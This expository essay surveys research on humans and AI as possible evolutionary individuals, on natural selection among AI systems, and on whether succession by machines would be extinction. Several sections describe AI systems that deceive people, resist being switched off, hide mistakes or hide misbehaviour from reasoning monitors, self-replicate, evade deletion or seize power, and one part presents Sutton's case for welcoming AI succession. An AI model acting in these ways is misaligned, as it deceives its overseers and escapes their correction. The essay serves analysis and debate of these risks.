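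He thinks a union of humans and AI would be far easier. Suppose everyone has a personal AI that learns from its user and influences whom she meets, how she looks after her health and what she buys. When she has a child, the child gets a new device with a copy of what hers has learned. This copying is enough to make the child's AI resemble the parent's, so nobody has to build AI into human genes. A law requiring everyone to have such a device and pass on its contents would be the scaffolding. Something like this already happens informally when parents hand down a phone with their apps and accounts on it.

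Selection could then act on people and their AI together. If one family's AI were unusually good at noticing illness early, more of that family's children might survive and have children of their own, and all these descendants would carry copies of the AI. The AI needs people from the start, and Rainey expects continued selection to make people need the AI as well. The partnership would then no longer depend on the law.

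An obvious objection is that hammers also affect people's survival, and people have passed on hammers and their designs for thousands of years without forming a human–hammer individual. Rainey accepts much of the comparison but replies that a hammer can hardly learn from its owner or respond to her, whereas an AI does both at once. This difference is a good reason to expect people to come to depend on AI much faster than on ordinary tools, but passing what the AI has learned down family lines still requires the rule.

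Rainey also asks which parent should pass on the AI. People inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, which prevents two lineages from competing within the child and harming it. He suspects that selection on the human-AI composite would likewise be most effective if only one parent passed on the AI.

He worries more that a government or a religious group could alter what children inherit to serve its own ends. This danger doesn't depend on evolution, because a law that gave every child a device for life would give whoever controlled the software power over the first generation, long before selection had changed anything.

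### Three routes to a composite

The microbe that became the mitochondrion came from outside the cell that took it in. AI would be different, because people make it. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey uses "autogenic" for a transition in which a lineage produces the new part itself. The nearest precedents are contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. Each began as cells in one animal's body, escaped to other animals and became a lineage that evolves by itself. These cancers harm their hosts, but they show that a body can give rise to a new evolving population. Rainey describes three routes by which AI might go further and join with people:

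| Route | Whether the AI reproduces | Whether the composite reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | No, people keep updating the same system | No |
| Replicating AI | Yes, in lineages of its own | Yes, if AI and human lineages stay together |
| Inherited AI | Only when it passes from parents to children | Yes, as part of a human family line |

Today's large language models broadly fit the description of persistent AI. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so the systems change a lot without having offspring. They can still alter human evolution by changing the conditions people live in, for example by influencing who meets whom. Rainey's borderline case is a society whose institutions let people have children only when paired with a particular AI system. People's reproductive success would then depend on their tie to that system, although the two still wouldn't reproduce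 as a unit.

Replicating AI would consist of programs that copy themselves with variations and evolve, perhaps in competition with people. If some lineages did better by helping people, they and people could form partnerships like those between species. Each side would keep some autonomy and would need ways to punish or abandon a partner that cheated. Rainey points out that reproduction would be hard to define in such systems, since engineers would be designing them while they evolved.

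Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. An AI that parents passed on to each child, and that helped form the child's mind, would be part of how the family reproduced. A beaver's dam, by contrast, may outlast the beaver and help its young, but it remains part of their surroundings.

Rainey wrote a shorter piece on the subject in 2025 with the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they cite AI's influence on people's choice of partners, careers and education as evidence that this might be starting. They add that people train AI,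 which then changes how people behave, and that people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions.

All of this is evidence of dependence and fits persistent AI well, but none of it shows composites reproducing. In 2023 Rainey called unions of humans and AI "imminently realizable", but his 2026 paper doesn't predict one, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear. His paper sets out what would have to be true before anyone could say a transition had happened, which is easier to defend than a prediction.

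Even if humans and AI formed an evolutionary individual, they wouldn't necessarily be a single mind. Selection can act on a whole oak tree, which has no mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats what would make a human–AI composite a single mind as a further question.

### Whether people fit the pattern

Other researchers have looked for a transition in human society without AI. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) traces the largest society of each period over the past 12,000 years, as its population rose from hundreds to more than a billion. Bands of hunter-gatherers had between two and four distinct roles, the first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, and a current American list of occupations has 5,412. People also became less able to leave and start again by themselves, because no small group had all the skills it needed. The Polynesians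 who settled Easter Island some 800 years ago are one of the few groups known to have done so. Carmel found similar trends in the evolution of animals from single cells and of insect colonies from solitary insects, so he proposes that human society is going through a transition too.

In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) compares human societies with the same biological cases and finds little resemblance. His reasons concern societies, but most of them can also be raised against treating a person and an AI as a single individual.

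Human groups overlap too much to be separate entities. A cell belongs to one body, but a person such as McShea might belong at once to his family, his tennis club, his university department and the county school board. Human–AI pairs also overlap at present, since one person may use several AI systems and one system may serve millions of people. Rainey's law would remove this overlap by giving everyone a single device.

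McShea also argues that societies mostly compete by growing or lasting rather than by having offspring. A stand of aspens that spreads from one root system can crowd out its rivals, but it tries only one design at a time, whereas complex adaptations come from reproduction because it tries many at once. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers this the most serious of the four reasons, and adds that people's inability to live apart from a society doesn't enable the society to reproduce. But the objection doesn't apply to Rainey's families, who would produce new composites whenever they had children.

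People divide labour less strictly than the cells of a body do, because people sometimes change occupations, while a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. A human–AI pair could divide its work more strictly than a society does, since only the human can give birth. For now, though, a person can take back most of the tasks she gives to an AI.

Finally, the parts of a larger individual tend to become simpler. Most cells in an animal's body have fewer internal structures than cells that live alone, because the rest of the body does so much for them. McShea sees no comparable loss in people and thinks that we are still physically able to survive alone in the wild. This seems to contradict Carmel only because McShea is writing about bodies and Carmel mainly about skills. Most office workers would do badly in a forest, although their bodies are much like those of people who did well there. People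 who rely on AI may lose skills, but their children can learn them again, whereas a cell that has lost genes can't pass them on to its descendants.

McShea admits that his judgements are impressionistic and that better data might change them. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), the introduction to the journal issue that published his paper alongside Carmel's and Rainey's, calls the whole field "still largely speculative". McShea's case is strong against the claim that societies are already individuals and weaker against the claim that human–AI pairs could become individuals, but it does not support the idea that such pairs have begun to do so.

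### Slow families and fast firms

Even if families did inherit their AI, selection would act on them very slowly. Suppose one kind of inherited AI helps people raise 10% more children than others, which is a large advantage, and every child gets a copy from its mother. If 1% of mothers have it now, half will have it after about 48 generations, or more than 1,400 years at 30 years a generation. AI companies now release new models several times a year, so no design would stay the same long enough for this selection to matter.

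Rainey expects people and AI to become dependent on each other quickly, because AI can learn and respond in real time. But learning within a lifetime is different from selection between human-AI composites. Such learning could leave people unable to do without AI in a few decades without producing a new evolutionary individual.

Businesses could change much faster than families. In his 2026 paper, Rainey observes that firms differ and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce, and that AI might change this. An AI could come to hold a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge, and ways of training staff and making decisions. Someone could then copy the AI to a new place, where it would recruit people and build a firm much like the first.

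A delivery company might do this with an AI that plans routes, hires drivers, sets their shifts and learns from every complaint. The owners license a copy to an investor in another city, and within a month the copy has hired 200 local drivers. The new firm adapts its copy slightly to suit its needs, and when it does well, it licenses copies of the adapted AI. Firms that seldom produce successful copies become rare. If the firms that copy successfully had the same 10% advantage and produced a new generation every year, they would go from 1% to half of the market in 48 years. With a new generation every month, it would take four years.

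The people in such a firm would be replaceable in a way the AI wasn't. Rainey expects firms to select, train and keep employees according to how well they comply with the AI's routines and decisions. This could happen even if nobody valued obedience for its own sake. Firms whose staff often overruled the AI would gradually disappear if they copied themselves less faithfully and faithful copies did better.

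A driver could still resign, unlike a cell in a body, and she could have children whether or not the firm survived. The parts of this composite are jobs, and the people in them come and go. How much the ability to resign protected her would depend on what other work she could find. If every delivery company in the country ran on descendants of the same AI, a driver who left one would just end up working for another.

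### When copying isn't heredity

A composite has heredity only if offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble everyone else, and copying an AI doesn't guarantee this. If a company gives the same model to every family, a child's AI will be exactly like her mother's, but also exactly like her neighbour's. Selection would then have no differences between families' AIs to act on. In Price's equation, Z would be the same for every group, so Cov(W, Z) would be zero.

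Frequent updates have much the same effect. Suppose a family's AI has learned something valuable over 20 years, and the company that runs it replaces the model every few months. The replacement may erase what the AI learned, or the company may notice the improvement and give it to all its customers. Either way, the family loses its advantage over other families. A chain of firms whose headquarters updates every branch would be in the same position, and by McShea's account would be growing, like the aspens, rather than reproducing.

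People learn from friends, teachers and strangers as well as parents. Nejad Kourki cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny's argument that many cultural traits therefore have no clear parent, which makes it hard for selection to build on them. An AI that takes in information from the whole internet and from millions of users has the same problem in an extreme form.

Rainey would answer that heredity depends on the rule of transmission, and people can choose the rule. An AI could get its general abilities from a company and still keep private memories of one family, which no update replaced and no other family received. Those memories could differ between families and pass from parents to children. But nobody seems to have measured whether they would affect how many children people had.

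The objection describes present-day AI well, but it should reassure people only to a limited extent. Central updates make a human–AI individual less likely because they put everyone's AI under the control of a few companies. Giving each family or firm its own AI would reduce the companies' power, but it would also create the variation that selection could act on.

### What the parts of a new individual lose

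In every transition that biologists recognise, the parts have lost autonomy. Genes in a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently. Most cells in an animal can't found a new animal, and a cell that starts dividing at the body's expense is a cancer. The parts may gain protection in return. Carmel sees both the loss and the gain in the history of human societies, which have met more of their members' needs while controlling them more closely. Nejad Kourki disputes that the two must go together, citing research by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, which found that some of the earliest cities managed complex affairs without much control from above.

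One partner can also lose far more than the other. The two microbes that formed the complex cell both left descendants in it. An archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes and regulates the cell. A bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes, with only 37 left in human mitochondria. Mitochondria are extremely successful by evolutionary standards, with hundreds or thousands in many of our cells, but almost everything they do depends on instructions from outside them.

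Rainey warns that humans could become the mitochondria of a human–AI composite, "an essential but subordinate role". Selection on the composite would favour whatever arrangement left the most descendants, and the AI might well be better at coordinating the whole. Humans would not be in charge merely because they had created the AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology reports that he and Hochberg describe a possible division of work in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information hub. This is close to the division between mitochondrion and nucleus.

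Hochberg is less worried, saying that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy and formed more complex and stable kinds of life. But the stability of the whole doesn't guarantee the welfare of its parts. A body stays healthy partly by destroying cells that no longer serve it, and people have interests that cells don't. Hochberg and Rainey also want societies to steer the process so that people keep their agency, which would mean resisting the usual loss of autonomy.

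The mitochondrion lost its genes over very many generations, and humans couldn't literally do the same in any period worth planning for. Other close partners, such as corals and their algae, have kept much more independence. Milder losses could come sooner. People in a composite might be healthy, numerous and necessary to it, but unable to leave it or change how it worked. This might happen without anyone dominating them. On Pettit's definition, natural selection can't dominate anyone because it has no will, but an AI that knew it could overrule people would dominate them.

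People would have the most influence at the beginning, while the partnership still depended on rules they had made. Voters could repeal a law that passed AI from parents to children, and a court could forbid a firm to copy the system that managed its staff. Rainey thinks people might miss this stage, because AI would still look like a tool. After several generations, children might be unable to learn, work or find a partner without the AI they had inherited. Their parents could still vote to end the inheritance, but doing so would handicap their own children.

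## Natural selection among AI systems and the replacement of humans

An AI that parents passed on to their children, or that ran a firm full of people, would spread only if those people did well enough to keep it going. Natural selection could also act on AI systems independently of people, so that a system might spread whether or not it benefited them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that this is likely and that people could lose control of their future as a result. Three years later, in *Eigenism*, he looked for reasons an AI might have to care about people.

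### Traits that help an AI spread

Hendrycks's argument has six steps:

1. Companies and governments will build many AI systems, which will differ from one another.
2. New systems will resemble older ones, because developers adapt and imitate what already works.
3. Some kinds of system will spread faster than others.
4. Some traits that help a system spread, such as deceiving people or being hard to switch off, are bad for people.
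5. Competition will keep people from weeding out these traits.
6. Once AI systems do everything better than people, groups that include people will lose to groups that don't.

The first three steps are the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which don't require genes or even living things. Web browsers, for example, meet them. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

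Hendrycks supports the fourth step by comparing an AI that a company can easily switch off with one that has become part of its daily operations. The second is more likely to still be running in ten years. He also imagines that some companies tell their AI not to break the law, while others tell it not to get caught. An AI with the looser instruction has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law would be profitable and go undetected. In the standard extinction argument, a system seeks power because power helps it reach its goals. Hendrycks's argument doesn't require systems to seek power, because the systems that last are those that happen to gain it.

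He calls such systems "selfish", meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. He includes an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, includes an AI that helps people build more intelligent AI if the result is harder to understand. A combine harvester that replaces farm workers would also fit the definition. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that selection favours selfish AI, but showing that this is alarming takes further argument.

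Much of the argument depends on the sixth step, where Hendrycks argues that the usual reasons for cooperation wouldn't protect people. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but a far more capable AI would gain as little from people as people gain from ravens. Animals also help their relatives, and we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Cooperative groups often beat selfish ones, but an AI group might do better without human members, just as adding toddlers wouldn't improve a jury of adults. People would then be a burden, since the group would have to feed them and wait for their decisions.

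People who lost all work to AI would die only if they also lost the income, land or energy they live on. Hendrycks mostly predicts that humans would become a "second-class species" whose survival depends on AI, just as the survival of gorillas depends on humans.

### From 1% to half

A small advantage can eventually decide which systems are common. Suppose that 1% of the AI assistants in use are slightly worse than the others at admitting mistakes. Managers think they are more reliable and renew them more often, so in each round of renewals this variant spreads 5% faster than the rest. For every 99 ordinary assistants there is one of the variant at the start, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. The variant makes up half the total when

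1.05^n = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

| Round | Variant's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 188 | 99% |

Nobody intended this. Each manager wanted a reliable assistant, and together they filled the economy with assistants that hide their mistakes.

How long it takes depends on the length of a round. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, assume that one cycle of training and releasing a model lasts three months to a year. At that pace, 94 rounds would take 23 to 94 years. A program that copied itself every day would need about three months.

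The calculation assumes that copies keep the trait and that no better variant appears. It also assumes that rivals don't adopt the trait themselves, which would spread it faster, and that there are enough copies for luck to average out. In a simple model, a single new copy with a 5% advantage dies out by chance about nine times in ten.

A steady advantage matters too. Suppose a variant gains 10% on its rivals in each of nine rounds, then loses 70% in the tenth because a fault disables most of its copies. Its average gain is 2% a round, yet the ratio of its numbers to theirs falls to 71% of its starting value. Lo and Zhao therefore judge a variant by the average logarithm of its growth, which gives proper weight to such losses.

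The least plausible assumption is that nobody notices or responds for 94 rounds. The calculation is also only about which AI systems are common, so it doesn't show that the number of people would fall.

### Breeding AI like dogs

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. People have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so selection has made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then drawing a conclusion that follows only when there is no breeder.

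Some writers treat control of reproduction as the mark of domestication. By that standard, dogs are domesticated, but house cats are only partly so because most choose their own mates. AI is more like dogs, since people decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing with other models in the wild.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more optimistically that people select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive systems, and that we therefore needn't worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate us. It warns instead that such systems will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

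AI developers have begun to share their work with AI, as Anthropic's figures for Claude show. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that the traits of future systems will depend partly on how well earlier ones design and spread their descendants, although people will at first decide which systems get computing power. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI designing its successors would be planning rather than evolving blindly. But that planning would protect people only if the AI cared about them. Dogs came to suit people because people chose which ones to breed, and an AI might select its successors for other traits.

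### Models that customers choose

Whether the comparison with dogs is reassuring depends on who does the selecting. Customers can drop a model they dislike, so one that openly defied them would soon lose their business. But they can select only for what they notice. Pugs often struggle to breathe because breeders wanted flat faces and paid too little attention to the effect on the dogs' airways. Similarly, Claude's users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly.

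Models that spread by pleasing customers are likely to be compliant, as Boudry and Friederich expect, and some will be bad for those customers. But this kind of selection doesn't lead to AI replacing humans, because these models need people in order to spread.

### Models that competing firms choose

Hendrycks argues that AI developers mostly choose what will keep them competitive, so he sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection here. A firm with rivals has less freedom than someone who breeds dogs for pleasure, because if it removes a harmful trait that wins business, another firm will sell systems that still have it.

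He finds some evidence in the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used to beat the world champion in 1997. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves because these are far more capable, and AI has become much harder to understand as an unintended result.

War could put even more pressure on people to give AI systems autonomy. In Hendrycks's example, commanders believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, and that refusing means certain defeat. They may accept that risk, even though no commander wants uncontrollable weapons.

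Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it and regulators enforce it. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security. They make a similar case for nuclear power, which is now one of the safest sources of energy.

But a plane crash is widely reported and costs the airline money. A firm whose AI successfully misled a regulator would face no such loss, and many of the people who lost work or influence to the AI wouldn't be the firm's customers. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI could fail in far more ways than a reactor, and that engineers understand it less well.

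Hendrycks is right that competition limits which traits a single AI developer can select for, but common rules could change the selection for all developers. A standard doesn't put an airline at a disadvantage if its competitors must also meet it. AI companies don't yet have this protection, as their uneven pauses in 2026 showed.

### Models that copy themselves

The comparison with dogs applies only when there is a breeder. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would have "gone feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that such systems could become selfish and dangerous. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry considers this threat better founded than the one from instrumental convergence, because Darwinian selection is known to produce selfish creatures and works in computers as well as in nature.

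Researchers have tested whether AI systems can take the first step, which is copying themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covered thirty models from eight families. The researchers gave each model tools for operating a computer and had it plan, act and check the results until it finished. They reported that such systems could copy themselves. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) built a stricter test, which measures both whether a model can make a working copy of itself and whether the copying can continue on different computers.

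Copying itself in a test is much easier for an AI system than establishing a population outside the laboratory. Each copy there would need a computer and electricity, and it would have to avoid deletion long enough to copy itself again. To evolve, the copies would also need some way of changing. Most computer viruses don't evolve, because they spread without any variation.

Language models might be able to supply the variation themselves. According to Stuff, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who published a paper on the subject in 2026, suggest that a model could work out what it needed to survive, then find and add the code for it. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment does the selecting, as The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reports.

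Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns what AI systems can do, while selection still acts mainly through people. Developers decide which models to train and release, and customers decide which to keep using. But even selection by people can favour concealment. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

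Boudry and Friederich also object that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, and that designers would have to miss its growing selfishness over many generations. The first point holds for deliberate deception, but selection can also produce deception without intent, as when a cuckoo lays an egg that looks like its host's. If developers release whichever models pass their tests, they will release models that behave well along with models whose faults the tests don't reveal. The second point is stronger, because developers can improve their tests, though they would have to do so faster than the models got better at passing them.

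If AI systems went feral, deleting them would have the same drawback. The copies that survived each search would be the hardest to find, so an incomplete search could leave a more elusive population than before.

### When helping people would pay

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that the extreme conclusions of Hendrycks's paper rested on verbal arguments, and he asked for a proper model. Lo and Zhao's paper provides one and shows that selection could favour AI that helps people, but only under demanding conditions.

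In the model, an AI system either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to copy itself. Helping usually slows its spread. Occasionally, though, a shared fault disables every system of one kind, and people decide which systems to restore. If they mainly restore systems that have helped them, helping improves a system's chance of being restored, and a kind of AI that helps may outgrow one that doesn't.

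Natural selection would favor helpful AI systems only if people rewarded the particular systems that helped them. If a helpful AI made people richer and they bought more computers for every kind of AI, the unhelpful kinds would gain just as much without putting any resources into helping.

When restoration is the only reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

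Here p is the chance of a shared fault in each round, and c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. People restore a system that helped with probability s and one that didn't with probability 1 − s. The AI's own ability to recover, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it, is a. If f comes out negative, selection favours no help at all. With a 2% chance of a fault and a 10% cost of helping, the results are:

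| Accuracy of people's choices (s) | AI's own ability to recover (a) | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 80% | 0 | None |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | None |

With these numbers, helpfulness disappears if people's accuracy falls below about 86%, or if AI systems can recover about a fifth as well alone as with people's help. Helpfulness could therefore disappear well before AI became independent of people.

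Even the 20% in the first row might not be enough for AI to benefit people overall. If helpful behaviour did people as much good as the rest did them harm, more than half of all behaviour would have to be helpful. In the model, people can therefore die out even though selection favours some help. Their one safeguard is that AI may be unable to recover without them. It would then weaken as their numbers fell and do them less harm, so it couldn't drive them to extinction. This safeguard depends on Lo and Zhao's assumptions about how the two populations affect each other, and it wouldn't protect people from an AI that acted all at once.

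People may also stop rewarding the systems that really help. Checking which ones do takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so each person is tempted to leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao model this as selection among people, which would take generations, but a company deciding whether to pay for an audit faces the same temptation today.

### Conditions for partnership and for replacement

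Evolution could lead to partnership or to replacement, and three conditions do much to decide which.

| | Favours partnership | Favours replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reproduction | The AI spreads only when its human partners do well | The AI spreads whether or not people do well |
| Policing of conflict | People can find harmful systems and stop them spreading | Harmful systems can hide, or people can't do without them |
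| Control of copying | People choose, under rules that bind all developers | Competition dictates the choice, or AI systems make it |

Rainey's inherited AI would reproduce along with people, whereas companies copy today's models according to what sells. Lo and Zhao's selective restoration partly substitutes for this shared reproduction by making an AI's survival depend on whether it helped people.

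People might also need AI to police other AI. Hendrycks proposes a coalition of AI systems that would act against any member that tried to seize power, much as people have often united against tyrants. He admits that the coalition would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and that it might turn against people.

Whoever controls copying also influences the other two conditions, because they can decide whether an AI must help people in order to spread and whether a harmful one may continue. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI. That would prevent a race between breeders, but it would give whoever held that control enormous power. Sharing control among several developers under common rules would reduce that danger, though somebody would have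 to enforce the rules.

People can still influence what spreads without centralising control. In the example of the assistants, managers kept renewing the variant because they couldn't see the mistakes it hid. If a law made suppliers pay for independent checks and publish the results, the variant would lose its 5% advantage. If it then spread no faster than the others, it would remain at about 1%.

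## Whether being succeeded by machines or altered humans is extinction

If machines or altered humans eventually replaced today's people, some writers would call it extinction and others would call it humanity growing up. They disagree partly about what would happen and partly about what "extinction" means.

A species can end in two ways. It can die out and leave no descendants, as the dodo did in the seventeenth century. It can also change so much over many generations that biologists give its descendants a new name, a process they call *pseudoextinction*. *Homo erectus* seems to have ended both ways. Many researchers think some of its African populations evolved into later humans, including us, while the last known population, on Java, died out a little over 100,000 years ago.

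As a lineage changes, every child belongs to the same species as its parents, so the point at which one species becomes another is partly a convention. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) uses "posthuman" for beings who are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". We could use such a standard to decide roughly when our species ended, but not whether anyone had lost anything.

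If people altered their bodies step by step and kept having children, their lineage would continue in a changed form. It would end if machines replaced people, because the machines would not be their biological descendants. Kurzweil's merger could begin as gradual alteration and still end the lineage if merged people eventually stopped having biological children.

### What could continue

Biological extinction means only that a lineage ends. People may care more about the survival of particular individuals, or of things they value, such as love, fairness and curiosity.

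Bostrom defines an *existential catastrophe* as an event that prematurely ends intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. This definition doesn't mention humans, so humans could die out without an existential catastrophe if worthy successors carried on. The definition could also cover a permanent tyranny under which billions of people remain alive.

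| Case | The same persons | The human lineage | What people value | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people's neurons one at a time | Probably continue | Continues if people can still have children | Continues | No |
| Everyone uploads and no bodies remain | Disputed | Ends | Continues if uploads are conscious | Only if uploads aren't conscious |
| Machines have human values but no human ancestors | End | Ends | Continues | Not if the machines are conscious |
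| Altered descendants share none of our values | End | Continues | Ends | Depends on what they value instead |
| Successors have no consciousness | End | Ends | Almost all lost | Yes |

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The entries for neuron replacement and uploading depend on whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. In *Mind Uploading*, excerpted from his 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) imagines tiny robots entering a brain. Each attaches to a neuron, learns to simulate it, takes its place and moves on to another, until a computer does all the brain's processing. If every replacement sends the same signals as the original neuron, the person behaves just as before and still says she is conscious.

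Chalmers concludes that she would stay fully conscious, because he finds both alternatives very implausible. If her consciousness vanished all at once, replacing a single tiny part would make the whole difference. If it faded, then at some stage she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing colours. In his view, consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer, rather than like simulating a rainstorm, which makes nothing wet.

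The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch disagree, because on their theory a digital simulation of a brain lacks the physical structure that consciousness requires. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that this commits them to the view that consciousness would fade gradually during the procedure. It adds that if a supporter of their theory underwent the procedure, the digital version would still argue that digital simulations can't be conscious.

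That would be strange, but it wouldn't refute the theory, since the procedure guarantees that the person says the same things whether or not she is conscious. Chalmers expects that once people had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few would doubt that those friends and relatives were conscious. He is probably right, but people would believe they were conscious even if they weren't. A population deciding whether to upload could therefore learn very little by asking those who had already done it.

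Even if the upload is conscious, it might be someone else. Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month. He might die gradually, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us too. So Dave seems to survive.

A different example suggests the opposite. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer and leaves the original unharmed. The man who walks out of the clinic seems to be Dave and the upload a copy, so it is hard to see why destroying the man would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo a scan that destroyed his brain. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) argues that this preference is a mistake.

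The two methods are also hard to separate. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing one every second would take about 2,700 years. Any practical method would have to replace many neurons at once, and nobody knows how many could be replaced together before one method became the other.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive a similar process, in which a machine destroys the person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38% said the person survives, 31% said the person dies, and the rest chose neither answer. If the first group is right and people would survive uploading too, everyone could upload and the human species could die out without a single person dying, but if uploading kills people, everyone would be dead, even though their copies would think they had survived. Bostrom's definition wouldn't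 count even those deaths as an existential catastrophe if the copies were conscious and lived well.

### Heirs to our values or only to our genes

Machines with human values but no human ancestors might preserve much of what people care about, somewhat as Roman law outlived the Roman Empire. But machines that wiped out humanity to take its place would lack an important part of those values, which include not wanting anyone to kill your children. This kind of succession makes sense only if humanity ended some other way, for example because people chose to have no more children.

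Altered descendants with none of our values would continue the lineage, but we might find them more alien than the machines. New values aren't bad in themselves. People in 1300 would have found many of ours shocking, yet most of us think we have improved on some of theirs. It matters whether the descendants changed their minds for reasons their ancestors could have understood or a company edited their desires to make them better workers.

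Bostrom called a world of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them "a Disneyland without children". Chalmers argues that an exact working copy of a conscious brain would be conscious, but this doesn't rule out such a world, because today's AI systems aren't copies of brains and their successors may not be either.

### The case for succession

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for welcoming successors in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Together with his later work, it amounts to this:

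1. What matters most about people is their minds and not their genes.
2. Genes pass to children, but much of a person's mental life dies with her.
3. Machines are beginning to have minds and could inherit ours.
4. Nobody thinks humanity goes extinct when children replace their parents.
5. Machines that inherited our minds would likewise be our children, so their replacing us wouldn't be extinction.

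The third step was speculative at the time. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and expected machines that learned like mammals within about 50 years. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University includes in a collection of predictions, he called robots "a continuation of us" and said they were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us.

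Language models that learn from human writing have made the third step easier to believe, but they take in a civilisation's records without preserving anyone's mind. If Moravec's complaint is that hard-won memories die with each person, training machines on books doesn't solve that problem, though uploading might.

The comparison with children has another weakness. Parents die whether or not they have children, and their children continue the family, but machines might replace children people would otherwise have had.

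Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argues that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power.

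Patel accepted all of this, but two of the steps are open to doubt. Without a world government, stopping AI development is hard but, as human cloning suggests, not impossible. Intelligence may explain why humans have more power than other animals, but within human societies the most intelligent people seldom have the most money or power.

Sutton then argues that people should welcome succession. He divides the history of the universe into dust, stars, life and designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how their minds work, but designed minds can be understood and deliberately improved. He thinks it is up to us whether we regard such minds as our offspring, and that we should be proud of them. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the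 future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

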